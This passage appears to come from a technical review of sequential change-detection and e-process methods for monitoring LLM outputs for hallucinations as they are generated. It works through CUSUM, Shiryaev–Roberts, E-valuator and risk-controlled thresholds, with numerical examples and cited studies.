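The CUSUM makes no assumption about when a hallucination is likely to begin. If labelled responses show how often hallucinations start, a monitor can use that information. In 1963 Albert Shiryaev solved the problem for the case where each token has the same small probability ρ of being the onset, given that no onset has occurred yet. According to Karunamuni and Zhang's *Empirical Bayes Detection of a Change in Distribution*, the best rule stops once the probability that the change has occurred exceeds a fixed level.

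The monitor updates this probability, p, in two steps at each token. It first allows for the chance that the hallucination begins at this very token:

q = p + (1 − p)ρ

It then applies Bayes' rule, where L is the likelihood ratio of the new observation (8 for a flag and 0.63 for no flag):

new p = qL / (qL + 1 − q)

With ρ = 0.01, p = 0 at the start and flags at tokens 1, 3, 4 and 6 as before, the probability after tokens 1 to 6 is 7%, 5%, 35%, 82%, 74% and 96%. A monitor with a 95% threshold raises the alarm at token 6, the same token as the CUSUM.

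The threshold means that, if the model of the data is right, at least 95% of the alarms come after a hallucination has begun. Among all rules that meet a given limit on the probability of a false alarm, Shiryaev's has the shortest average delay. This limit applies to the share of alarms that are false, not the share of sound responses that the monitor interrupts. If almost all responses are sound, a monitor could interrupt very few of them and most of its alarms could still be false.

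Veeravalli and Banerjee base the choice between the two approaches on whether the distribution of the onset is known. A developer with thousands of labelled responses from the same model and task could estimate ρ and use Shiryaev's rule. A developer covering new models and subjects would have less reason to trust the estimate. How much ρ matters depends on the probe. When α, the permitted probability of a false alarm, is small, the delay is roughly |ln α| / (D + |ln(1 − ρ)|). With the example flag and ρ = 0.01, D is 0.556 and the second term in the denominator is only 0.01, so nearly all the information comes from the probe. With a very weak probe, the timing of the alarm would depend almost entirely on the length of the response.

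Approximations for this rule are also less accurate when delays are short. Veeravalli and Banerjee compared a refined formula with simulations of data whose mean rises by one standard deviation. When the false-alarm probability was about 12%, the formula predicted an average delay of 10.3 observations and the simulations gave 6.9. When the probability was about six in a million, the formula predicted 30.2 and the simulations gave 27.6.

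The Shiryaev–Roberts rule is the limit as ρ approaches zero, so it needs no estimate of ρ. It sums the likelihood ratios for all possible onsets, whereas the CUSUM uses only the largest. Pollak and David Siegmund compared the two rules for a change in the drift of a continuous random process, with false alarms kept rare. According to *Numerical Comparison of Cusum and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (2009), they found that the CUSUM did better when the change came at the start and the Shiryaev–Roberts rule did better when it came late.

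A variant of Shiryaev's rule skips observations while the probability of a change is low, so it may suit monitors whose scores take a lot of computation, such as those that run a second model. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021) report in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* that, for normally distributed data and moderate false-alarm limits, this variant cut the number of observations by more than half while keeping the delay within 10% of the original rule's.

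### When the distributions are unknown

All these rules assume known score distributions for faithful and hallucinated text. Errors about faithful text are especially harmful. If the probe flags 10% of faithful tokens on an obscure subject, instead of the 5% its developer measured, and the threshold stays at 6.91, the CUSUM's run length before a false alarm drops from about 7,000 tokens to about 450.

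Most theory assumes that the signal's distribution on faithful text is known, because normal data is plentiful, and that its distribution after the change is uncertain. The generalised likelihood ratio rule estimates the unknown part from the tokens seen so far. At each token, it considers every possible onset and picks the hallucination flag rate that best fits the tokens since then. In the six-token trace, four of the six tokens are flagged, so the best-fitting rate is 67%, which raises the sum at token 6 from 7.40 to 8.27. On faithful text too, the rule picks the rate that gives the largest sum, so it needs a higher threshold than the CUSUM for the same run length.

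For a broad class of distributions, Lorden showed that as false alarms become rare, the generalised likelihood ratio rule is about as fast as one that knows the true distribution. A mixture rule, which averages over the possible rates instead of picking the best one, has the same property. Both rules need more computation than the CUSUM because they usually cannot be updated through a single running number, so in practice they are applied only to a limited window of recent observations. A third option is to design the CUSUM for the least favourable case, such as the faintest hallucination signal one wants to catch. Veeravalli and Banerjee note that this can clearly beat the generalised likelihood ratio rule when the false-alarm limit is moderate.

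Fixing a false-alarm rate is difficult when the normal behaviour is uncertain, as with a probe applied to new topics, because the rate varies with that behaviour. Mei (2006), in *Sequential Change-Point Detection When Unknown Parameters Are Present in the Pre-Change Distribution*, instead fixes the delay for a given kind of change and minimises the frequency of false alarms.

For hidden states, which contain thousands of numbers, estimating the two distributions separately is hopeless. But the rules need only their ratio, and a probe can learn that directly. If a probe trained with the cross-entropy penalty gives accurate probabilities, Bayes' rule implies that

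ln(p / (1 − p)) = log-likelihood ratio + ln(π / (1 − π)),

where p is the probe's output for a token and π is the share of hallucinated tokens in the training data. Suppose π is 4% and the probe gives a token a score of 0.2. The left side is −1.39 and the last term is −3.18, so the log-likelihood ratio is +1.79. A score far below 0.5 can thus be substantial evidence of a hallucination, because hallucinated tokens are rare to begin with.

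This conversion works only if the trained probe's probabilities are calibrated. The probes of Obeso and colleagues would probably need recalibration first, because their training gives extra weight to the marked items and increasingly rewards a single high score in each one.

Running a CUSUM on an imperfect score still works, only more slowly. Itkin gives a formula for how much more slowly. Let Y be the amount the score adds to the sum at each token, which must be negative on average for faithful text and positive for hallucinated text. Find the positive number ω for which e^(ωY) averages exactly 1 on faithful text. For long run lengths and independent observations, the delay is then about

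ln γ / (ω × average Y on hallucinated text).

The denominator takes the place of D and is never larger than D. The two are equal only if the score is the true log-likelihood ratio, apart from a shift or change of scale. Doubling every score halves ω and leaves the delay unchanged, so making a probe uniformly more or less confident does not shorten the delay.

### When tokens depend on each other

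Neighbouring tokens share most of their context, so a probe's scores for them are unlikely to be independent. If a probe produced a new result only at every second token and repeated it in between, each chance flag would count twice. With the threshold at 6.91, the run length of the CUSUM would fall from about 7,000 tokens to about 400, even though the probe would still flag 5% of faithful tokens.

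For dependent data, the monitor replaces each log-likelihood ratio with a conditional one, which measures how much evidence the new score adds given all the scores before it. In the example, the repeated result would add nothing. Lai proved that under certain conditions a CUSUM of these conditional ratios is again as fast as possible when false alarms are rare. The best achievable delay becomes ln γ / I, where I is the long-run average evidence per token.

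In practice, someone has to model how each score depends on the earlier ones, for both faithful and hallucinated text. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, recommends change detection for the different task of monitoring a deployed model across many interactions, and expects the same difficulty there. The change may be in how scores depend on earlier ones, and the scores may not settle into a stable pattern afterwards. A simpler remedy is to set the threshold by running the monitor on a large amount of real faithful text and counting the false alarms, though this does not restore optimality.

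### When the change does not last

A worn factory machine keeps producing bad parts until someone repairs it, but a hallucination may end within a dozen tokens. The median length of the items that Obeso and colleagues labelled was five tokens, and the average in Itkin's data was eleven.

With the threshold at 6.91 and the sum at zero when the hallucination begins, the example monitor has a 9% chance of raising the alarm during a five-token hallucination and a 55% chance during an eleven-token one. The average delay of 12 tokens applies to hallucinations that continue until the monitor detects them, and is of little use for those that end first. Lowering the threshold to 5 raises the five-token chance to 32%, but makes false alarms about six times as frequent.

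*Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration* (2022) argues that minimising the average delay may be the wrong aim if an alarm after the change has ended is as bad as no alarm. The natural alternative is to maximise the probability of an alarm while the change lasts, for a given limit on false alarms. Xie and colleagues distinguish this problem from one in which the data pass through several temporary phases before settling into a lasting new pattern. For the second problem, researchers have developed versions of the CUSUM that allow for phases of unknown length. These could suit a hallucination whose signal is strong at first and then weakens without disappearing.

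The new aim can also change which rule is best. If an alarm counts only at the first token of the change, the optimal rule is the Shewhart chart, which compares the current token's log-likelihood ratio with a threshold and ignores earlier tokens. The false "96" in the Forth Bridge response is an example, because it is a single token.

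## First view: the start of a hallucination is a change to be detected

The single false token in the Forth Bridge response is shorter than most hallucinations in RAGTruth, where the median length is five words. Once a model has written a false claim, that claim becomes part of its input, and the next words often build on it. Itkin therefore treats a hallucination as a change that lasts for a while, which is the kind of change the CUSUM was designed to detect.

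This view is appealing mainly because users would notice a delay in detection, and the theory gives the shortest possible delay to compare a monitor against. If that minimum is ten tokens and a monitor takes eleven, a better alarm rule can save at most one token, so the developer needs better observations to shorten the delay further.

In an earlier paper, *Hallucination Detection for Generative Large Language Models by Bayesian Sequential Estimation*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2023) applied sequential analysis to retrieved evidence rather than internal states. After each retrieval step, their method either stops with a verdict of "belief" or "disbelief" or continues. They report better precision than existing methods with fewer retrieval steps on average. The method resembles Wald's test more than the CUSUM, because a claim is either true or false throughout and there is no onset to find.

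Xie's proposal for monitoring deployed models works on a longer timescale. It scores each completed interaction and raises an alarm when the system's behaviour seems to have shifted, for example in its hallucination rate or refusals, perhaps after a model update. The operator can then recalibrate the system or call in human reviewers. Xie would base the scores mainly on the visible record because internal states differ between models and are often inaccessible.

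A change detector is no use if its score barely moves when the failure begins. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) tested the CUSUM and four other change detectors on quality scores for each turn of 100-turn conversations with GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B. Accuracy fell from about 0.6 to 0.1 within twenty turns, but the logical coherence of the answers fell far less, and repeated answers to the same question became more alike. No detector gave a reliable early warning across models. Şenol also found that a single conversation of this length can reveal only very large drops.

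### Two states fitted to human labels

Itkin models a response as switching between a faithful and a hallucinated state with fixed probabilities. Itkin estimated these probabilities by counting how often each label followed the other in RAGTruth's training responses, which contain about two million tokens written by GPT-4, GPT-3.5, three Llama-2 chat models and Mistral-7B. The next token was hallucinated 0.44% of the time after a faithful token (the onset hazard) and 90.7% of the time after a hallucinated one (the persistence).

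A hallucination in this model lasts 1/(1 − 0.907), or about 11 tokens, on average, and a faithful stretch lasts about 227. A response of 120 tokens, roughly the average length, would contain a hallucination with probability 1 − 0.9956¹²⁰, or 41%. In the test set, 35% of responses contain one. The two figures should differ somewhat, because responses vary in length and hallucinations may cluster in some of them.

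The model assumes that the next label depends only on the current one. Itkin tested this by letting the next label depend on the last two, three or four labels. The additional labels improved the log-likelihood by only 0.33%, 0.30% and 0.32%, and Itkin concludes that one label is enough. But the improvements stayed about the same size, so the test does not show how far back the dependence goes.

The model also implies that a hallucination is equally likely to end at any token, however long it has lasted. Itkin's companion paper, *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection*, fits the same kind of model to words instead of tokens and finds a persistence of 0.902. That would make the median length seven words, but the observed median is five. Real hallucinations vary more in length than the model predicts, with more short ones and a few very long ones. The short ones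 are the hardest to detect with a rule that accumulates evidence.

### The floor of 1.3 tokens

Lorden's bound, ln γ / D, requires an estimate of the KL divergence D. To obtain one, Itkin fitted two bell curves to each of the monitor's 33 features, one for faithful tokens and one for hallucinated tokens. Treating the features as independent of each other and adding up their divergences gave D ≈ 3.5 nats per token. For a run length of 100 tokens, the floor is

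ln 100 / 3.5 = 4.61 / 3.5 ≈ 1.3 tokens.

A run length of 100 is a lax requirement, since it allows about one false alarm per sound response. Itkin estimates that limiting interruptions to 1% of sound responses would require a rate of about one false alarm in 10,000 tokens. This stricter limit would raise the floor only to 9.21/3.5, or 2.6 tokens. If the estimate of D is right, a monitor could in principle detect hallucinations quickly with few false alarms.

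The lower bound on the delay is too coarse to show whether the onset token counts towards the delay, and here one token makes up most of that bound.

### A network that learns the increment

A CUSUM needs the correct log-likelihood ratio for each token to reach the floor. The fitted bell curves did not provide it, and a CUSUM based on them took about 41 tokens. Itkin therefore trained a recurrent network, which reads the features of one token at a time and carries a memory from each token to the next (64 numbers in each of two layers). After reading a token, the network outputs the probability that it is hallucinated. Itkin trained the network on the human labels with the cross-entropy penalty, which is lowest on average when the output equals the true probability given everything read so far.

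In the two-state model, that true probability follows a simple recursion. Let π be the probability that the previous token was hallucinated. Before the monitor sees the new token's features, the probability that the new token is hallucinated is

q = 0.0044 (1 − π) + 0.907 π.

The features then multiply the odds q/(1 − q) by their likelihood ratio L. In logarithms,

new log-odds = ln(q / (1 − q)) + ln L,

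so each token's log-likelihood ratio is added to a total carried over from earlier tokens, as in a CUSUM. And because q never falls below 0.0044, however long the faithful text has been, a new hallucination never has to overcome a large deficit. This lower limit does the work of the CUSUM's reset to zero.

The earlier probe flags 5% of faithful and 40% of hallucinated tokens. If it flags tokens 1, 3, 4 and 6, as before, and π starts at 0, the probability after each of the six tokens is 3%, 2%, 17%, 60%, 43% and 84%. A network that has learned the recursion would produce the same numbers without anyone specifying the hazard, the persistence or the likelihood ratios.

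Itkin uses three existing results to support the comparison. First, the best detector for a change in a hidden two-state process applies a threshold to the probability that the change has occurred. Second, cross-entropy training recovers the log-likelihood ratio. Third, a recurrent network can approximate the required updating to any desired accuracy. Together, these results imply that a sufficiently large and well-trained network would approach the delay of the best CUSUM. Itkin presents this as a limiting result, so it doesn't guarantee anything about a particular trained network.

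The argument has a gap because the network isn't trained to estimate the quantity the optimal detector uses, which is the probability that a hallucination has begun at some point, even if it has since ended. Token labels train it to estimate the probability that the current token is hallucinated. So after a five-token hallucination ends, the network's output should fall, although the false claim is already on the screen.

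Itkin used the network's output in two ways, applying a threshold to it directly and summing its log-odds in an explicit CUSUM. The CUSUM counts some evidence more than once, because the log-odds at each token already reflect earlier tokens. On faithful text, the correlation between neighbouring scores was 0.94.

### Why no score can exceed the KL divergence

The earlier formula for an imperfect score divides ln γ by ω times the average of Y on hallucinated text. Here Y is the amount the score adds to the sum at each token, and ω makes e^(ωY) average 1 on faithful text. Itkin calls the divisor the score's information rate and proves that it cannot exceed D.

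Itkin uses a result called the Donsker–Varadhan formula, but elementary steps are enough. Let p₀(x) and p₁(x) be the probabilities of observing x on a faithful and a hallucinated token. Multiply each p₀(x) by e^(ωY(x)) and call the result r(x). Because e^(ωY) averages 1 on faithful text, the values of r add up to 1, so r is itself a probability distribution. Rearranging the definition gives

ωY(x) = ln(r(x) / p₀(x)).

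Apart from its scale, then, any usable score is the exact log-likelihood ratio for some imagined kind of hallucination whose observations follow r. The next step is to average both sides over real hallucinated tokens. Since ln(r/p₀) = ln(p₁/p₀) − ln(p₁/r),

rate = D − (average of ln(p₁/r) on hallucinated tokens).

The term in brackets is never negative. For any positive z, ln z is at most z − 1, so the average of ln(r/p₁) over hallucinated tokens is at most the average of r/p₁ minus 1. The average of r/p₁ is at most 1 because the values of r add up to 1. So ln(r/p₁) averages at most zero, and ln(p₁/r) averages at least zero. The rate is therefore at most D, and the delay is at least about ln γ / D. The gap between the rate and D measures how far the imagined hallucinations are from the real ones.

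The example probe, for which D is 0.556, shows this on a small scale. Itkin's recipe subtracts from every score the midpoint between the average score on faithful text and the average on hallucinated text. That midpoint is 0.11, so a flag adds 1.97 to the sum and an unflagged token subtracts 0.57. Solving for ω gives 1.19, and the probability of a flag under r is then 0.05 × e^(1.19 × 1.97), or 52%. The CUSUM is therefore tuned for hallucinations that cause flags 52% of the time instead of 40%, and its rate drops to 0.528. The rate thus depends on the constant subtracted, contrary to Itkin's statement that a log-likelihood ratio reaches the maximum rate with any constant added or subtracted.

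The loss for Itkin's recurrent network was much larger. With ω = 0.95 and an average Y of 0.82 on hallucinated text, its rate was 0.78 nats per token, less than a quarter of the estimated 3.5. The predicted delay at a run length of 100 is therefore 5.9 tokens instead of 1.3.

### Why rescaling confidence does not help

The proof also shows that multiplying every score by the same number doesn't change the delay, because ω adjusts to keep the product ωY the same at every token, which leaves r and the rate unchanged. Temperature scaling, a common remedy for overconfident models, divides all the log-odds by one number, so it cannot shorten the delay.

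Changing the shape of the score can help in principle. Itkin tried isotonic regression, which keeps the order of the scores but can stretch some parts of the range more than others. This raised the rate only from 0.78 to 0.87. Itkin also added a training penalty for scores that fluctuated on faithful text. The fluctuations shrank, but the gap between faithful and hallucinated scores shrank in nearly the same proportion, and the delay did not improve.

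When the scores follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ and means 2m apart, the rate is 2m²/σ². The AUC alone then determines the rate, which equals z², where z is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability equal to the AUC. The logistic regression in the companion paper had an AUC of 0.730, which implies a rate of 0.38, and Itkin measured 0.35. The recurrent network's AUC of 0.802 implies a rate of 0.72, and the measured rate was 0.78.

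For these detectors, then, the information rate adds little to the AUC. Neither the AUC nor a formula that treats tokens as independent accounts for the timing of the evidence. The network's delay among the hallucinations it caught was 11.5 tokens, about twice the 5.9 that the formula predicted. When Itkin corrected the formula for the correlation between scores, the prediction rose to about 126 tokens. Itkin explains that neither version applies well because the alarm usually comes before the correlation has died out.

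### How far to trust the floor

The estimate of 3.5 nats depends on bell curves that fit the features badly, because many of the features are yes-or-no values, such as whether a word appears in the source. A CUSUM based on the correct distributions should come close to the floor. The CUSUM based on these bell curves took 41 tokens, which is further evidence that they fit badly.

Bell curves also give a lot of weight to changes in spread. A feature that keeps its average but triples its standard deviation adds 2.9 nats to D, while one whose average moves by one standard deviation adds 0.5. In the July 2026 version of the paper, Itkin reports that shifts in the averages account for 0.40 of the 3.5 nats. A rule that adds up weighted features can use only those shifts, and at 0.40 nats the floor would be about 12 tokens. To use the rest, a score has to respond to unusual values in either direction.

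As a check, Itkin estimated D from the distances between neighbouring data points, without using bell curves. This gave 2.8 nats and a floor of 1.6 tokens, which Itkin takes as confirmation. But the method has sizeable errors. When Itkin used it to measure how much a set of random features added to D, the result was −0.59 nats instead of the correct value of zero.

The assumption of independent tokens is a bigger problem. Of the 33 features, 20 describe the text, and many are running averages or totals that change slowly. Seven are entailment features, which the companion paper bases on scores for whole sentences. In "It opened in 1896 and still carries trains today", every token would get the same entailment score. That score can suggest that the sentence contains an error, but not where the error begins, and repeating it at each token adds no evidence.

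A live monitor would not have the whole-sentence score until the sentence ended. Another feature, a token's relative position in the response, depends on the response's final length, which is also unknown during generation. If the features behind the floor were computed this way, they contain information that a live monitor would get only later.

Itkin argues that dependence between tokens makes the true floor higher than 1.3, because correlated observations provide less evidence. This is plausible for these features but not a general rule, because how scores vary from one token to the next could also change at the onset. A monitor that detected this change could be faster than the formula suggests.

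Lowering the theoretical floor does not necessarily make a monitor faster either. Itkin had Llama-2-7B-chat answer each prompt five more times and measured how far the new answers contradicted each sentence of the original. These measurements added 0.83 nats to D by the nearest-neighbour estimate. But when the network was retrained with them, its rate fell from 0.57 to 0.53 nats and its delay did not improve. Itkin attributes most of the shortfall to compressing many features into one score.

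### Change detection on hidden states

The last six of the 33 features come from TinyLlama, a small outside model that reads the finished text. Itkin calls them generator log-probabilities, but the companion paper shows that they do not come from the model that wrote the response. The floor of 1.3 tokens does not limit a monitor that reads hidden states, because its D could be larger or smaller. Itkin suggests hidden-state probes as a possible source of features whose averages shift more when a hallucination starts.

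As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have run a CUSUM on hidden-state scores to detect hallucinations. Researchers have run it on other signals during generation. *Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models* (2026) and *CUSUM-Shaped Inference-Time Monitoring and Targeted Re-Decoding* (2026) both track the entropy and repetitiveness of the text. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) adds up how surprising an agent's behaviour is compared with successful runs.

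*Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) used the CUSUM to detect when a model had settled on an answer. After each reasoning step, the researchers prompted the model for its current answer and measured the entropy. On Qwen3-4B, answers were right less than 20% of the time before the entropy dropped and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Across three models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, stopping at the CUSUM's alarm used 11% fewer tokens and gave an average accuracy of 63%, three to four percentage points above two other stopping methods. The drop in entropy was large and lasted to the end of the reasoning, which made it easier to detect. A hallucination of five or ten tokens would give the CUSUM much less evidence.

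*I May Not Have Articulated Myself Clearly* (2026) reports a less favourable result for change-point detection. How strong the instability signal was during reasoning predicted more than whether the detector had fired.

Work on hidden states, by contrast, uses relevant signals but simpler rules. *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* assumes, like Itkin, that hallucination is a persistent two-valued state, but estimates it from hidden states at each reasoning step without a CUSUM. *Prediction of Prediction (PoP)* (2026) describes a score based on activations that crosses a fixed threshold within an average of 1.2 tokens of a factual error's onset. This figure can't be compared with Itkin's floor, which it appears to match, because it is reported without a run length to a false alarm.

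The closest study of onsets, *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, concerns models that get stuck repeating themselves rather than hallucination. De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on hidden states to warn that the repetition was about to begin. They set each threshold so that at most 5% of sound validation responses would raise an alarm. The median first alarm came 172 tokens before the repetition began on Apertus-8B and 137 tokens before on Llama-3.1-8B, but 108 tokens after it began on Mistral-7B. The early alarms may partly reflect the length of the response, because repetition on the first two models usually began after the point where sound responses had ended.

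If hidden states also change before a hallucination, a hidden-state monitor should look for that earlier change rather than the onset in the text. De Negri and colleagues point out that Itkin's evaluation does not count an alarm before the first false token as a detection. A monitor that raised an early alarm could stop the model before it wrote anything false and still be scored as having missed the onset.

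## Second view: a monitor needs a guaranteed false-alarm rate

The second view holds that avoiding interruptions to correct responses matters more than speed. It requires a proven upper limit on the per-response false-alarm rate, which is the share of correct responses in which the monitor raises at least one alarm. Recall and speed matter only for choosing among monitors that stay within that limit.

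The false-alarm rate is hard to measure in use because nobody can tell whether an interrupted response would have been correct. The developer therefore has to establish its limit beforehand.

Unlike Itkin's evaluation, this view counts an alarm before the first false token as correct if the response would have gone wrong anyway.

### Why frequent checks break an ordinary threshold

Each check is another chance of a false alarm, so the probe that wrongly flagged one supported item in ten could interrupt almost every correct 30-item answer.

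Experimental scientists have the same problem. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, trace it to research on extra-sensory perception in the 1940s, when experimenters kept collecting data until the result looked significant. The paper also mentions a survey of more than 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted checking for significance before deciding whether to collect more data.

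Even with a single check, a score that gives accurate probabilities is not enough to guarantee a chosen false-alarm rate. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a score accurately assigns 99% of responses a 0.5% chance of being correct and the other 1% a 50% chance. The few correct responses are split about equally between the two groups, so a monitor that stops every response with a chance below 1% stops about half of the correct ones. Its false-alarm rate is about 50%, although the threshold might suggest 1%.

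### The e-process as a bet

Ramdas and colleagues explain the remedy as a gamble. A gambler starts with one unit of money and bets against the hypothesis that the response is sound. At each token, the gambler stakes everything on a ticket whose payoff depends on the new observation. If the response is sound, the ticket's average payoff must be at most 1, so the gambler can't expect to make money.

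The likelihood ratios from Wald's test give such a ticket. With the example probe, they multiply the stake by 8 after a flag and by 0.63 otherwise. On faithful text, the average multiplier is 0.05 × 8 + 0.95 × 0.63 = 1. The gambler's money is the running product of these ratios.

An e-process is a running quantity that is never negative and whose expected value on sound responses is at most 1 when monitoring stops. This must hold for every stopping rule, including rules that depend on what has happened so far.

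Suppose the gambler stops on reaching 20 units, or at the end of the response if that never happens. Let q be the chance of reaching 20 in a sound response. The gambler has at least 20 units with probability q and at least zero otherwise, so the average is at least 20q. Since the average cannot exceed 1, q is at most 1/20. In general, a monitor that raises the alarm when an e-process reaches 1/α interrupts at most a fraction α of sound responses. This is Ville's inequality, which the mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939. The bound holds however often the monitor checks. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) describes the result as a version of Markov's inequality, a basic bound for a single observation, that covers all times at once.

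As in Wald's test, overshooting the threshold keeps the true false-alarm rate below the limit. For the example probe and a threshold of 20, the rate is about 2.5%. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows that the threshold is also conservative when the number of observations is limited. This is because the gambler may still have some money when a response ends, and that money counts toward the average of 1.

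The false-alarm guarantee requires a bet that is fair on sound responses, meaning that its expected gain is zero. In watermark detection, we can construct such a bet exactly. A watermarked model chooses its words partly according to a secret random sequence, and anyone with the key can compute a number for each token that is uniformly distributed if the text has no watermark. *Online LLM watermark detection via e-processes* (Su, Wang and Zhao, 2026) uses these numbers to test text token by token. No one has a comparable formula for the distribution of a hallucination score on sound text.

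### E-valuator

Sadhuka and colleagues monitor agents, which are language models that work through a task in steps such as a line of reasoning or a web search. After each step, another model called a verifier scores the work so far. E-valuator turns these scores into alarms. Its null hypothesis is that the final answer will be correct, and its statistic after step t is

Mₜ = f_wrong(s₁, …, sₜ) / f_correct(s₁, …, sₜ),

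where s₁ to sₜ are the scores so far and the two functions are the probability densities of that sequence among responses that end wrong and responses that end correct. Because the densities describe the whole sequence, the scores can depend on each other. With the exact densities, M is an e-process, and no other e-process has a higher average logarithm on responses that end wrong.

Nobody knows these densities, so E-valuator learns their ratio from responses with known outcomes. At each step, a logistic regression uses the scores so far to estimate g, the probability that the final answer will be correct. As with a probe's score, Bayes' rule then gives

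Mₜ = (1 − g)/g × π/(1 − π),

where π is the share of correct responses in the training data. If π is 60% and g is 0.2, M is 4 × 1.5 = 6. A limit of 5% requires M to reach 20, which happens when g falls to about 0.07.

The learned ratio is only approximately an e-process. If the regression tends to underestimate g, M can average more than 1 on correct responses, and Ville's inequality no longer applies. Sadhuka and colleagues therefore use a separate set of correct responses to set the threshold. They record the highest value of M in each response and choose a threshold that few of these values exceed. A response sets off the alarm at some step exactly when its highest value exceeds the threshold, so comparing that value with the threshold accounts for the checks at every step.

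This procedure works for any score, whether or not it is an e-process. So in the calibrated version, the limit on false alarms comes entirely from the calibration responses, and the density ratio affects only recall and speed.

The researchers tested two tool-using agents, with Claude Haiku 3.5 as the verifier. They also tested Claude Sonnet 4, with a model trained to score its reasoning steps as the verifier. Neither verifier read hidden states, and both were weak, with AUCs between 0.59 and 0.70 on the six sets of problems. The calibrated E-valuator stayed within every limit tested on all six sets. The table shows results for HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, with a limit of 40%.

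| Method | False-alarm rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier score, uncalibrated | 60% | 84% |
| Density ratio, threshold from a variant of Ville's inequality | 41% | 84% |
| Density ratio, calibrated threshold (E-valuator) | 31% | 78% |
| Verifier score, calibrated threshold | 12% | 36% |

The variant in the second row uses a lower, random threshold at the last step, which is valid for an exact e-process. Its false-alarm rate exceeded the limits on four of the six sets, probably because of errors in the estimated ratio. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) tested the plain 1/α threshold on mathematics solutions by Mistral-7B, and the false-alarm rate exceeded the limits of 5% and 10%.

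The last two rows do not show how much of the difference in recall comes from the density ratio, because the calibrated verifier score had a false-alarm rate much further below the limit. Claude Haiku 3.5 writes its probabilities as text, so many responses probably share the lowest score, and no threshold can separate them. A 40% limit would also be far too lax for most uses.

With a false-alarm limit of 30% on MATH, a set of competition problems, E-valuator stopped failing responses after 5.5 steps on average, while the other methods took at least 6.8. Many of its alarms came right after the first step, so the scores may partly reflect how hard a problem is rather than a mistake in the solution. In another comparison on MATH, stopping early saved 16% of the tokens but lowered accuracy from 57% to 49%, a loss of about one in seven correct answers.

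### When the error comes late

E-valuator needs no onset because it compares whole responses that end well with whole responses that end badly. A gambler who bets on individual tokens has the same problem as Wald's test without a lower boundary. After 14 unflagged tokens, the gambler in the example has 0.0016 units left. Four flags in the next six tokens raise this to 2.6, far below 20.

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, solve this by starting a new e-process at every token. In terms of the gamble, a new gambler arrives at each token with one unit, and the monitor tracks the total money of all gamblers. If Lₙ is the payoff at token n, the total is

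Mₙ = Lₙ × (Mₙ₋₁ + 1), starting from M₀ = 0.

This is the Shiryaev–Roberts rule when L is the exact likelihood ratio. Tracking only the richest gambler's wealth instead of the total gives CUSUM. In the example, the total after the six tokens is about 5,000, because the gamblers who arrived near the onset had lost little before it.

The false-alarm guarantee holds because the gamblers can't expect to gain on faithful text. Their average total at the time of an alarm is therefore at most the average number of gamblers who have arrived, which is the average number of tokens read. Since the alarm comes only when the total reaches 1/α, the average run length to a false alarm is at least 1/α tokens.

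The proof requires only that L average at most 1 on faithful text, whatever came before, so tokens need not be independent. If a probe's score p averages at most 0.1 on faithful text, regardless of the preceding tokens, then L = 1 + 5(p − 0.1) meets this requirement, whatever the rest of the distribution looks like. A score of 0.8 multiplies the money by 4.5, and a score of zero halves it. Shin and colleagues applied a detector based on averages to a basketball team's winning margins, which have no obvious distribution. But the guarantee fails on an obscure subject if the probe's average score on faithful text rises to 0.2.

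Controlling the average run length does not limit the share of sound responses interrupted. To limit that share, Shin and colleagues give the gamblers smaller starting amounts that add up to at most 1, so that Ville's inequality covers their combined money. Late onsets then take longer to detect. If the gambler who arrives at token j starts with 1/(j(j + 1)), the one at token 15 has 1/240 of a unit and needs an extra ln 240 = 5.5 nats of evidence. At the example probe's 0.556 nats per token, this takes about ten more hallucinated tokens. For an onset at token 300, it takes about twenty, which is longer than many hallucinations last.

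### One threshold set by risk control

Schirmer and colleagues use a monitor that raises the alarm the first time a score falls below a fixed threshold, where a low score means that the text is probably wrong. The monitor does not accumulate evidence, so whether it interrupts a response depends only on the lowest score in that response. They choose the threshold by risk control, a family of methods that use labelled examples to keep an error rate below a target.

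The simpler version controls the false-alarm rate on average. It uses the highest threshold for which

(k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ ε,

where n is the number of correct calibration responses, k is the number of them that the threshold would flag, and ε is the target. With 199 correct responses and a target of 5%, (k + 1)/200 can be at most 0.05, so the threshold may flag at most 9.

If a new correct response comes from the same source as the 199 calibration responses, its lowest score is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the combined ranking. A threshold equal to the tenth-lowest calibration score flags 9 calibration responses. It flags the new response only if that response takes one of the ten lowest places, which has a probability of 10/200, or 5%.

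That 5% is an average over all the sets of 199 responses the developer might have collected. The developer has only one set, and its lowest scores may be unusually high or low. If the scores vary continuously, the true false-alarm rate exceeds 5% for 46% of such sets and exceeds 7% for about 10% of them.

The stricter version controls the rate with high probability, meaning the true rate exceeds the target for at most a small share δ of possible calibration sets. Sadhuka and colleagues calibrate their threshold this way. With 199 responses, a target of 5% and δ = 5%, their binomial calculation lets the threshold flag at most 4 of them. The average false-alarm rate is then 5/200, or 2.5%, so the developer uses only half of the permitted false alarms and loses some recall, but can be more certain about the threshold actually in use. Schirmer and colleagues use a different bound for the same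 purpose.

The stricter version also needs more data. Keeping the false-alarm rate at or below 5% on average is possible with 19 correct responses, but keeping it there with 95% probability takes at least 59. With fewer than 59, Sadhuka and colleagues' procedure sets the threshold to infinity, so the monitor never raises an alarm.

### What the limit leaves open

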